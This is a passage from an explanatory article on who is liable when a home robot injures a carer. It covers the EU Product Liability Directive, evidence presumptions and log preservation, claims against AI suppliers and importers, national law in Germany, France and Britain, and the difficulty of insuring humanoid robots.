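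The carer's best claim is against the manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive, if the country has put it into national law. She can claim even though she didn't buy the robot or agree to its terms. She has to prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court would very probably expect a home robot not to knock over someone standing in a doorway.

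Blaming the woman's habit would not help the manufacturer much. Under the directive, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, even if the robot was safe when sold. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries may not allow this defence. The argument seems weak here because engineers already know that updates can interact badly with learned behaviour.

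The carer's main difficulty is that the manufacturer has nearly all the evidence. *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, summarises how the directive helps her. Courts will presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, if the robot did not meet mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, though she would still have to show that it was likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

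A person injured by a robot should ask for its logs quickly, because they are crucial to her claim. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers and importers to supply machines that can keep data on safety-related decisions for one year and records of safety-software versions for five. These records are meant for authorities checking whether a machine complies, and the regulation gives an injured person no right to see them. A court hearing her liability claim can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, but she generally has three years to bring that claim, and the most useful data may be gone by then. A lawyer's letter in the first week asking the company to preserve all its records could determine whether she wins.

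She may have claims against others too:

- The company that supplied the robot's AI model could be liable if its software was defective and contributed to the accident. Osborne Clarke suggests that liability may even reach firms that labelled the training data.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.
- If an agency employs her, it has a duty to provide a safe workplace, and it should have asked what the robot does when she is there. Workplace accident insurance may pay her first and recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards.

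The woman is unlikely to be liable under the directive, because she didn't make the robot and waving it through a doorway is ordinary use. She might still be liable under national law. In Germany, the carer would normally have to show that the woman was careless, for example by ignoring a warning in the app. French law can hold the person in charge of an object liable without fault, so the outcome could depend on whether the woman or the manufacturer really controlled the robot. If a robot learns by itself and receives overnight updates from its manufacturer, it seems fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible.

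The result could be different if the robot had gone on sale before 9 December 2026, because the older liability rules would apply, and it is less clear how they treat software and later updates. The result could also differ in Britain, where the new directive doesn't apply. Osborne Clarke notes that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't address AI or software, and that the Law Commission is reviewing the law.

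### Can anyone insure it?

A right to compensation is of little use if the manufacturer has closed, as Moxie's did. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. Many buy product liability cover anyway, but a policy may limit the total it pays in a year, and one faulty update could injure people in many homes in the same week. Insurers normally assume that few customers will have accidents at the same time, but that assumption is unsafe when robots share software.

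The household's position is less clear. Many home insurance policies cover injuries the policyholder accidentally causes to others, but most were written without humanoids in mind. There seems to be no standard household policy for them yet, and when Genatowski asked to add hers, her insurer thought she was joking. The woman should ask her insurer to confirm in writing whether her policy covers the robot, its updates and injuries to a paid carer, since policies often exclude injuries to employees.

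Insurers hesitate partly because the injury rate is so uncertain. Suppose that a serious injury costs €200,000 and that 1,000 robots have worked in homes for a year without causing one. The upper bound on the rate is then about 0.003 injuries per home per year, so the expected annual cost could be as high as €600 per home, but it would be €60 if the true rate were a tenth of that bound. An insurer will find few customers if it charges €600 and may lose heavily if it charges €60.

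Published figures on operating hours, injuries and near misses would narrow that range. Until those figures exist, a manufacturer confident in its robot could include insurance in the price, with cover for bystanders and a fund that survives the company's closure. Governments could make such cover compulsory, as they do for cars. This would burden small companies, but without it the carer bears the risk that nobody can pay for harm the robot causes.
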